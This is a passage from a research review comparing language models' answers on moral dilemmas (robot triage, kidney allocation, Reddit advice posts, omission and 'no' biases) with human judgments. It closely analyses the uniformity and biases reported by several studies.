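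Ng and Kasneci's audit, published in June 2026, gives more direct evidence of how uniform a model's answers are, although its data date from April 2025. It tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and a DeepSeek model in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. In the prompts, a social robot had to decide whom to help first: a larger or smaller group, a younger or older person, or someone of higher or lower status. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, so its answers could vary.

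In 52.4% of cases, all 100 answers were the same. When the choice was between sparing many and sparing few, the figure was 70.3%, and 87.5% for GPT-4o. A hundred people drawn from a population split 70 to 30, roughly the Japanese split on sparing more lives in the Moral Machine, would almost never all agree. Language made only a modest difference, with unanimous answers in 45.8% of cases in Japanese and 56.2% in Spanish. Telling the model which country it was in did not make its answers more varied, but asking it to reason step by step reduced the share of unanimous cases to 27.1%.

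The models were very uniform, but these figures don't measure how much they exaggerated human preferences, because nobody gave the robot dilemmas to people. Ng and Kasneci compare only the ranking of countries, since a share of robot decisions is not on the same scale as a Moral Machine preference. They also always listed the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status first, which could have inflated those choices. The order can't explain all of the uniformity, because the models chose the second option in 64 of the 302 unanimous cases.

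GPT-4o made firm choices about status, but they favoured opposite sides in different scenarios, so averaging them would make the model look moderate. In the care scenario, all 100 runs often agreed on giving a therapy session to a homeless patient over a chief executive. In the travel scenario, all 100 usually agreed on giving the last ticket to a celebrity over an ordinary traveller.

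## Choosing which patient receives a kidney

The Moral Machine data rarely include many answers to the same dilemma. Experiments on kidney allocation ask many people about the same few pairs of patients, so researchers can see how people divide over each pair. Dickerson and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave these pairs to nine language models and compared the models' answers with people's.

### Fourteen pairs of patients

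Each question describes two patients who need the only available kidney. The patient who doesn't receive it is likely to die within a year. The question gives each patient's age, number of child dependents, and number of alcoholic drinks per day before the diagnosis. Nine of the 14 pairs differ in only one of these attributes, with three pairs for each attribute. The other five differ in two or three, such as a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none.

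The human answers come from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which recruited about 60 Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks and required them to choose one patient from each pair. Their disagreement varied by pair, with the less popular patient receiving between 3 and 22 of 60 votes (5% to 37%) across the 15 questions in the original experiment.

The models, all from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered the 14 questions 60 times at a temperature of 1, for 840 answers per model. Within a run, the model's earlier answers stayed in its context.

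### How uniform the answers were

People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. The published figures for the models range from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 (two answers out of 840) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These figures seem to count a model's departures from its own usual choice, not from the human majority's. The pair-by-pair results support this for seven of the eight models with a published figure. The exception is GPT-4o, whose published 2.98% is much higher than the single stray answer in its pair-by-pair results would give. The difference matters most for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the three pairs where the patients differed only in dependents, most people favoured the patient with more, while Claude usually favoured the one with fewer. In those pairs alone, Claude went against the human majority in 143 answers, or 17% of its 840 in total. Its minority share is therefore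 at least about as large as people's, but it comes from taking the unpopular side on a few pairs rather than from being divided on many.

So the published range of 94% to 99% is good evidence that each model repeats its own choices far more than people agree with one another, but not that models agree with the human majority that often. The table shows how consistently five of the models chose the same patient in four of the pairs, and how often different models consistently chose opposite patients.

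| Share choosing the first patient | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 dependent, or 2 dependents (same age and drinking) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Aged 32 with 2 dependents, or aged 18 with none | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% | 20% |
| 1 dependent and 1 drink, or 2 dependents and 2 drinks | 0% | 10% | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Aged 55 with 2 dependents and 2 drinks, or aged 18 with neither | 2% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 2% |

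On the third pair, the five models together chose the first patient 45% of the time. Combined answers from several models can look as divided as those from a group of people, but three of these five models each almost never changed their answer.

Raising the temperature to 2 did little to vary GPT-4o's answers, which were still the same in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 pairs. By the formula given earlier, that temperature turns a 99 to 1 split into roughly 91 to 9, and ten answers drawn from a 91 to 9 split would all be the same less than half the time. GPT-4o must therefore have given its preferred answer a probability well above 99% at a temperature of 1 on most pairs.

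In the temperature test, six models almost completely reversed their choices on two pairs of patients between temperatures of 0 and 1, then reversed them back at 2. Temperature alone cannot cause this, because it never changes which answer is most probable. The two patients in each pair had probably swapped places in the extra runs, which would mean the models kept choosing the lighter drinker and the patient with more dependents throughout.

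### Agreement on age and drinking, but not on dependents

When the two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. These results fit the standard description of exaggeration, because the models favored the same patients as the majority but showed almost none of the disagreement found among people.

The models agreed with people less consistently about dependents. Besides Claude's reversal, Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the patient with fewer dependents in one pair and split 48 to 52 in another. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models agreed with people when only dependents differed, but Dickerson and colleagues report that these three models disagreed with people when age or drinking also differed.

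Preferences about dependents also changed easily. Asking each question in a fresh conversation changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient on five of the 14 pairs, and describing Patient B first also changed it on five. A new question order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient on six pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change on any. Nearly all the changes across all the models came on pairs where the number of dependents differed. The format seems to determine the answer when a model has no firm preference, as with Llama 3.1's choices on age and gender in the Moral Machine tests.

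### When one attribute decides everything

A second experiment tested how models rank the attributes. Its eight patient profiles combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). Pairing each profile with every other gave 28 comparisons. The human data came from 289 people in an earlier study, and each model made all 28 comparisons 30 times.

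People and models agreed on the two best and two worst profiles. For the profiles in between, people put more weight on age than on drinking, while several models did the opposite. Dickerson and colleagues also found that some models decided almost every comparison on a single attribute. They liken this to a lexicographic ordering, as in a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first is the same.

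Suppose two patients need a kidney: a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and skin cancer in remission, and a 70-year-old who has one drink a month and no other health problems. Under a lexicographic rule that puts age first, the 30-year-old gets the kidney regardless of drinking or health. The 70-year-old gets it if the rule puts drinking first. Someone who weighs the attributes together could favour the 30-year-old despite the drinking, then change their mind on learning about the cancer. Some of the human respondents chose the older patient in cases like this.

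The two DeepSeek models came close to always choosing the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to always choosing the lighter drinker. Dickerson and colleagues say these priorities hold regardless of the other attributes, which is slightly too strong. Their figures for how often each profile won imply that the DeepSeek models chose the younger patient in 96% to 97% of the comparisons between a young and an old one. Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker about 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 93%.

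A model that follows a rule of this kind can appear to have moderate preferences. Suppose a model always decides by age, uses drinking only to break ties on age, and uses health only to break ties on both. It chooses the younger patient in 100% of comparisons where age differs, the lighter drinker in 75% where drinking differs, and the healthier patient in 62.5% where health differs. The corresponding AMCEs are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The last two look like mild preferences, even though the model always makes the same choice in any given comparison. They are below 1 only because age sometimes overrides drinking, and age or drinking sometimes overrides health.

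The models' tendency to let one attribute dominate seems more stable than their choice of attribute. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the memory of earlier answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku went from putting drinking first to putting age first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health, chose whichever one was labeled Patient A in the prompt.

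### Cases that divide people

In contested cases, models sometimes oppose the majority's preference instead of exaggerating it. Dickerson and colleagues tested this with pairs of patients from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), some designed to produce near-total agreement and others to divide people. The models matched people on the easy pairs, but on several of the contested ones, most models preferred the patient that most people had turned down.

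Models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to obesity and time on the waiting list. In one pair, the first patient would gain five years of life, had waited seven years and was of normal weight. The second would gain ten years, work longer hours and had two elderly dependents, but had waited only three years and was obese. People chose the first patient 72% of the time, while the models' usual priorities favor the second. Models also tended to hold past crimes against a patient regardless of the other patient's drinking or family situation, while people were more willing to weigh these factors against each other.

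These are real differences in direction, and exaggeration cannot explain them. But some of the human majorities were slim. In the larger of the two experiments, 52 participants split 63% to 37%, 53% to 47% and 72% to 28% on the three contested pairs. With so few people, a 53% to 47% split is indistinguishable from a tie. A model that always picks the same side of that pair is 47 percentage points from the human split if it picks the majority side and 53 points if it picks the minority side, so its uniformity matters far more than which side it picks. In the smaller experiment, with 19 participants, only one of the three pairs meant to be contested fell below 75% agreement.

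Boerstler and colleagues instead tested whether people stick to their answers. They repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, switching the patients' positions and the order of their attributes. Repeating the pairs separates disagreement between people from wavering within one person. On the contested pairs in the larger experiment, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86% to 88% of the time. If everyone had chosen at random, the figure would have been around 60%, because about 20 random choices rarely split evenly. Most of the division therefore came from people holding different views.

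The same data allow a fairer comparison between a single model and individual people. The average participant departed from their own usual choice about 13% of the time on a contested pair, and about 1% of the time or less on an easy one. A model that never varies on contested pairs is more rigid than the average participant but still within the human range, because on each contested pair between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer. Participants also varied more when their other choices implied that the two patients were close in priority, and they took longer to give the answers that departed from their usual choice.

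### Flipping a coin

McElfresh and colleagues gave a separate group of 62 people the same pairs of patients, with the added option of flipping a coin. They chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. They chose the less popular patient in 8% of answers, compared with 17% in the group that had to choose. Some of the answers favoring the less popular patient in the forced-choice group therefore came from people who would rather not have chosen.

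People sometimes flip a coin even when they favor one patient. If coin flippers were indifferent, they would split evenly when forced to choose, and the less popular patient would have been chosen 23% of the time in the forced-choice group. The actual figure was 17%. On one question, 54 of the 60 people in that group picked the same patient, while 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so. A forced choice can therefore produce 90% agreement even when most people would prefer to leave the decision to chance.

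McElfresh and colleagues tried several mathematical descriptions of when a person becomes indecisive. In some, the person flips a coin if the patients are too similar. In others, the person does so if both patients are good candidates, if neither is, or if each is better in some respect. No single description fit everyone.

The language models almost never flipped the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so the most, and still much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with other ways of declining to choose:

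- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models were rarely indecisive under any of the four wordings, though the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin flip almost every time at a temperature of 2, but they were also producing gibberish, so these choices are not evidence of moral doubt.

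Some models also chose to flip a coin more uniformly than people did. With no memory of earlier questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped the coin every time on two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so on one. Doubt is reasonable when the difference in drinking is small, and McElfresh and colleagues report that most people would rather flip a coin when two patients differ by a single drink, but people were still divided over whether to flip.

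### Training models on human decisions

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, which means they trained existing models further on a small set of examples. The data came from McElfresh and colleagues' second experiment, in which 132 people each judged 40 randomly generated pairs. The models trained on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and then had to predict the remaining ten. A parallel version used answers from a group who could also choose to flip a coin.

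| Correct predictions | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

The gains are large for so little data, with Qwen 3 14B rising from 58.03% to 76.67% in the forced-choice test. The starting scores are low, given that random guessing would get 50%. Before training, the models also chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, and fine-tuning made them choose that patient more often.

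Accuracy can't show whether the models learned to disagree as people do, because a model can score well by always giving the popular answer. The prompts did not identify the respondent, so the models could not learn that one person cares about drinking and another about dependents. A simple decision tree trained on the same data scored 77.56%, which suggests that Qwen had learned about as much of the popular pattern as the three attributes allow.

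In another test, models made poor use of examples of a person's choices. Dickerson and colleagues showed eight larger models 20 of a person's forced choices and asked them to predict the other 20. The examples' effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about six percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 to a gain of about six for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices correctly predicted 82% of the rest.

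None of the four models flipped a coin before fine-tuning, but all of them did afterwards. They still failed to flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had, and in more than 60% of the cases where they did flip one, the person had chosen a patient. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate.

That may be right, but these percentages can't establish it. If 30% of people wanted to flip a coin for any given pair, and a model also flipped in 30% of its answers, its rate would match theirs exactly. But because the model has no information about which person it is predicting, it would miss 70% of their coin flips, and 70% of the flips it predicted would be for people who didn't flip. A better test would compare the rates of coin-flipping for each pair. This dataset doesn't allow that because each person saw a different random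 set of pairs, but the original questions would, since each has about 60 answers.

### When the patient may be to blame

In August 2026, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, three of the kidney study's four authors, published *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a test of newer models that appears to contradict the coin-flip result. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

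The two patients were identical except that Patient B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke. Both had the same prospects. The doctor could give the kidney to either patient or "decide randomly". In an earlier human study, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and the rest left it to chance. The models left it to chance in 82.6% of their answers. They also rated deciding on the basis of Patient B's habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

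Most model configurations nearly always chose an option that only a minority of people chose. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human split, but gave Patient B the kidney in about 20% of its answers.

Hosseini and colleagues point to the patients to explain why these models often chose chance when the earlier ones avoided it. In the kidney study, the pairs differed in age, dependents or current circumstances, which a model may treat as legitimate grounds for a decision. Here the patients differed only in blame for a past habit. The wording of the third option does not explain the change, because five of the models chose it 73.5% of the time when it read "flip a coin" and 79.3% when it read "decide randomly". Newer training could still be part of the explanation, since Llama 3.3 is the only model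 in both studies.

Asking each model many versions of the scenario in one conversation inflated the result somewhat. When Hosseini and colleagues asked every question separately, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%, still about twice the human share. Extended reasoning made the models slightly more uniform, raising the share of random decisions from 81.5% to 88.0%. In the social-robot dilemmas, step-by-step reasoning had instead made answers more varied.

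The study also measured how much people and models changed their ratings when a detail about Patient B changed. In one set of scenarios, Patient B had either stopped the habit after the diagnosis or continued. In another, Patient B had either known the habit could damage the kidneys or had no easy way of finding out.

| Rating | Change in people's average | Change in models' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
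| **Stopped or continued (five-point scale)** | | |
| Responsible for the habit | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Responsible for the illness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Responsible for not getting the kidney | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| **Knew the risk or could not have known (seven-point scale)** | | |
| Unfair to decide by the habit | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Responsible for the habit | 0.03 | 2.51 |
| Responsible for the illness | 0.41 | 2.99 |
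| At fault for not getting the kidney | 0.61 | 2.37 |

Stopping the habit affected people and models about equally. Patient B's knowledge of the risk affected models several times as much as people, and it also changed which patient the models chose. They gave Patient A the kidney in 24.2% of answers when Patient B had known the risk, and in 7.5% when Patient B could not have known.

Several features of the design affect how well these sizes can be compared. Models and people answered the same questions on the same scales, and both rated several versions of the scenario. But the models were also given three versions in which someone had wrongly told Patient B that the habit was safe, which may have drawn their attention to what the patient knew. Asking each question separately shifted the models' ratings by an average of 0.56 points, too little to explain drops of two or three points. The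 human figures for knowledge are the largest gaps between any two of three conditions, including one in which the patient didn't know about the risk but could easily have looked it up. If anything, using the largest gap makes people look more responsive to knowledge than they were.

A more serious limitation is that Hosseini and colleagues had only averages and standard deviations for the human participants. An average that barely changes could mean that hardly anyone cared whether the patient knew the risk, or that some people became more lenient towards an ignorant patient while others became harsher. Standardised effect sizes divide a change by the spread of the answers, so they grow larger when a model gives nearly the same answer each time. The raw points in the table are therefore a better guide.

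## Realistic and everyday moral dilemmas

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with relatives, friends and colleagues, while few will program a self-driving car or decide who gets a kidney. Two studies compared models with people on dilemmas closer to everyday quarrels. Russo and colleagues used posts from an online advice forum and found that models' verdicts matched people's poorly when people disagreed with each other. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models prefer doing nothing more strongly than people do, and that most models also lean towards answering "no".

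### Verdicts on forum posts

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users reply with a verdict and their reasons. Russo and colleagues collected posts from the second half of 2024, counting "not at fault" verdicts as judging the behaviour acceptable and "at fault" verdicts as judging it unacceptable. Because models' training data includes a great deal of this forum, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post as a neutral account without the forum's jargon. They then asked the same model three times whether the new text seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts for which it never said yes. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each. In one dilemma, a 15-year-old boy whose mother has died questions his father about plans to meet friends, and the father scolds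 him for being controlling.

The score is again the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that call the behaviour acceptable. The table gives the average gap at two temperatures. The panel's answers are split across all ten models.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel of ten models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
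| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5 72B and DBRX (2024) | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

Russo and colleagues summarise the gaps at temperature 1 as 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for Claude, though the Claude figure is slightly better than the individual Claude results suggest. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 narrowed every gap, by 0.03 to 0.12. The panel did best, probably because, as with the kidney patients, models that each keep giving the same answer can look divided when their answers are combined. Telling a model to answer as a commenter of a certain age, gender or political leaning produced gaps of 0.27 to 0.29, no better than those of the GPT models without such instructions.

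The gap grew as people agreed less. On dilemmas that divided people almost evenly, it reached 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the panel. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on a single verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable". They conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when people largely agree.

### How much of the growth is arithmetic

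A dilemma's consensus level, *c*, is the share of people who gave the more common verdict. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 1 − *c*, because it never gives the minority's. This gap rises from 0 when people are unanimous to 0.5 when they are evenly split, even though the model's behavior does not change. A model that flips a coin has a gap of *c* − 0.5, which falls from 0.5 to 0 over the same range.

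Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas by consensus level into five groups of 323 or 324. The table shows what the two simple strategies would score if consensus levels were spread evenly within each group.

| Consensus level | Always the majority's verdict | Coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
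| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both strategies average 0.25, the same as GPT-4o mini, so the overall average cannot distinguish a model that is too uniform from one that is random. The growth of the gap can distinguish them, because a random model's gap would shrink as people became more divided. The growth is therefore good evidence that the models' answers were too uniform, but weak evidence that they handle contested dilemmas worse than easy ones.

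On dilemmas that divide people almost evenly, the GPT models' average gap of 0.34 is well below the 0.5 of a model that always gives the same answer to a given dilemma. That average could come from the models typically splitting 84 to 16, or from their being unanimous on about two thirds of the dilemmas and evenly split on the rest.

On the dilemmas where people agreed more, the GPT models seem to have done slightly worse than a model that always sides with the majority. If their gap was 0.25 overall and 0.34 in the most contested group, it averaged about 0.23 in the other four groups. Always siding with the majority would give a gap of 0.20 in those four. Some of the GPT models' gap must therefore come from favouring the unpopular verdict, or from hedging where people did not.

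The results at temperature zero suggest how often models took the unpopular side. A model at this setting gives nearly the same answer every time, so its gap would be 0.25 if it always agreed with the majority. GPT-4o mini's gap was 0.34. If it was equally likely to take the unpopular side at every consensus level, the extra 0.09 means it did so on about 18% of the dilemmas. The same calculation gives 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both figures would be higher if the models took the unpopular side more often in contested cases.

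### What the models and the commenters were judging

Some of these errors may come from the rewriting, because people judged the original posts and models judged the new versions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 posts from the same forum. Retelling a post from another point of view, with the conflict unchanged, changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Changing the layout of the task, such as by asking for the explanation before the verdict, had a larger effect. Verdicts agreed across the structured formats only 67.6% of the time.

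The rewritten posts also don't always make clear whose behaviour is in question. In one that Russo and colleagues print, a 20-year-old supervisor reports her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, for breaking a shop rule that the cashier didn't know about. The model has to judge whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable. Forum members knew which sister had written the post, but the model isn't told, and if it judges the wrong sister, its answer could look like a moral disagreement.

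The Fragility study also measured uniformity on the original posts, which avoids this problem. It asked each model to judge 200 posts 15 times each and allowed five verdicts, including that everyone or no one was at fault. GPT-4.1's answers varied about as much as if it had given the same verdict 99 times out of 100 on every post. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost as consistent, while DeepSeek V3's answers varied about as much as a 93 to 7 split. Part of this consistency comes from the low temperature of 0.4. By the formula given earlier, a 99 to 1 split at 0.4 corresponds to roughly 86 to 14 at a temperature of 1.

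The human figures have a weakness too, because commenters can read one another's verdicts. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had 2,159 people each judge two dilemmas from the forum, then showed some of them how the forum's users had split. Those who saw the split changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group not told about other people's views. People who saw the split were more likely to waver when a larger share of users disagreed with them.

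If commenters are similarly drawn towards the majority, people judging alone would be more divided than the comments suggest, and models would be more uniform relative to people than Russo and colleagues found. The size of this effect on the forum is unknown, because the experiment showed people exact percentages after they had given a verdict.

### The values behind the verdicts

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. A classifier picked out the moral values mentioned in each explanation, and the researchers grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, including autonomy, care, respect and honesty, but models relied on them more heavily. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

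This looks like exaggeration in the reasons as well as the verdicts, but the comparison makes people look more varied in two ways. Models were prompted for a concise explanation, which leaves little room for secondary values, whereas commenters could write as much as they liked. The human figure also pools thousands of writers. One person who wrote 32 explanations for each of 1,618 dilemmas would presumably rely on a few favourite values too, and the study does not report how varied each commenter's values were.

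### Drawing a different set of values for each answer

Russo and colleagues then tried to make the models' verdicts more varied with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It has three steps:

- For each topic, they estimate how often commenters appeal to each of the 60 values, using the frequencies across the whole forum as a starting point.
- For each answer they want from the model, they draw a new set of values at random according to those frequencies, with a weight for each value.
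- They tell the model to judge the dilemma by that set.

One answer might rest mainly on honesty and family, and the next on privacy and safety. If these values support different choices in a dilemma, the verdicts should differ.

The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the panel to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas that divided people most. The ten values the models mentioned most often fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%. Two versions that replaced the 60 values with six broad categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory, brought no improvement.

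A gap of 5 points on the most contested dilemmas is weak evidence that the models match people, because coin flips would produce the same gap. The overall gap of 8 points is stronger evidence. Coin flips would average 25 points, and a model that favoured the majority's verdict by 75 to 25 on every dilemma would average about 12.5. The models could only average 8 if their answers were more divided where people disagreed and more uniform where people agreed.

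The 5-point figure is also suspiciously low. Even if a model's chance of answering "acceptable" equalled the human share, sampling error with 32 answers per dilemma would produce an average gap of about 7 points when people are almost evenly split. The average gap could be 5 points if the contested dilemmas had about 64 answers each, twice the average. Otherwise, positive and negative differences may have cancelled out in the calculation.

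Russo and colleagues do not describe testing the method on dilemmas whose comments they had not used to build the profiles. This matters less than it might, because each profile reflects a whole topic and contains nothing about how people divided over a particular post. The researchers point out that users often get only one reply, so they would not see the variety the method produces.

### A stronger preference for doing nothing

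People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by not acting, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung and colleagues tested whether language models share this bias by asking them either to advise someone or to answer as a person would. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

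| Study | People | Material | Result for the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 285, representative of the United States | 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good | Stronger preference for inaction than people, and more altruism |
| 2 | 474 | Moral dilemmas in logically equivalent wordings | Stronger preference for inaction again, and most models leaned towards "no" |
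| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit | Both results again |
| 4 | – | Llama 3.1 with and without chat training | Both biases only after chat training |

The moral dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices at work. To separate a preference for inaction from a preference for one of the outcomes, a researcher has to change which outcome follows from doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. If the question is whether to quit, helping others means keeping the job, which requires no change. A researcher can also word the question so that helping others does require a change.

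In the article's conflicts between self-interest and the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Averaged across both cases, the models chose the altruistic option about 75% of the time, 25 points more often than people.

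A study using only the first kind of question would have found the models about as altruistic as people, while one using only the second kind would have found them almost unanimous.

In the moral dilemmas, models exaggerated a human preference: people leaned towards inaction, and models leaned further the same way. In the conflicts between self-interest and the common good, people had no clear preference for inaction, so the models' preference for it was new. Dolan reports that people showed no such preference in the Reddit dilemmas either.

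### The pull towards "no"

The second bias, which has no human counterpart, is a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded. For example, a model may answer "no" when asked whether you should leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and also "no" when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help, which reverses its advice. 404 Media reports that rewording the Reddit dilemmas in this way changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

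Like the label bias in the Moral Machine tests, this pull can make a model falsely appear to exaggerate the majority's preference when the majority answers "no", and can hide real exaggeration when the majority answers "yes".

In the last of the four studies, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases. Dolan reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, while the version trained only to predict text did not. Neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise when developers train models to be chatbots.

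The comparison covers only one family of models. The results from its base model, which was trained only to predict text, are weak evidence because base models answer questions unreliably, and random answers would show neither bias. The results from Centaur are better evidence because it was trained to choose as participants in experiments do. However, this training could have removed a bias that the model already had.

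### Larger and newer models

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) object that 13 dilemmas are too few to compare models reliably. They wrote 218 pairs of questions on a wider range of moral conflicts. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. The first question is whether you will have your friend do it, and the second is whether you will stop your friend, who is about to do it. Someone who answers "no" to both lets the deer live in the first case and die in the second, so their answers favor inaction rather than either outcome.

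| | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (2026) | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 6% | 23% | 71% |

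Seven of the eight models answered "no" to both questions more often than "yes" to both, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse. Within each open model family, the larger model was less biased. The rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. On average, models answered "no" to both questions in 30% of these scenarios, compared with 17% of a random selection.

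The test cannot separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, because inaction is always the answer "no". A model biased toward answering "no" would therefore score as biased toward inaction. Lee and colleagues did not ask people the questions, so their results show how much the bias varies between models but not whether it is stronger than in people.

Huang re-examined the bias towards "no" in newer models, using some of the same dilemmas as Cheung and colleagues. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) scored −0.91 without extended reasoning. Of this, −0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 a bias towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) had almost no bias on the same test when not reasoning. In a further test with neutral labels, it tended to approve whatever course of action the question named, scoring 0.42. The tendency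 to say "no" therefore varies between models, and some newer ones lean towards approval.

Huang's results also help to explain how a model with moderate views can give extreme answers. Each model rated how acceptable it found the two courses of action in a dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let θ be the difference between the two ratings. Leaving response biases aside, Huang describes the probability that the model chooses the option it rated higher as

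*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−θ/*s*)),

where a smaller *s* means that a smaller difference is enough to settle the choice. For Claude Opus 5 (2026) at maximum reasoning, *s* was 0.03. If it rates one option just 0.1 higher than the other, it will choose that option about 97% of the time. At the other end of the range, where *s* was 0.95, the same difference leads to the higher-rated option only 53% of the time.

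All of these tests used a temperature of 1, so differences in temperature do not explain the range. Some of the newest models turn a slight preference into a near-certain choice, while others still choose almost evenly between the options. Huang did not estimate *s* for people. Each estimate uses at most 18 dilemmas, so the exact values are uncertain.

### Matching verdicts on different grounds

Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models from 2025 matched the majority's verdict on almost nine questions in ten. They also compared the reasons for those verdicts. In one question, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth gives the excuse that they stole the car. All three human annotators rejected the excuse, and two of them called it irrelevant to the duty to pay. Every model also rejected it, but called it morally wrong, which is a judgment about the theft.

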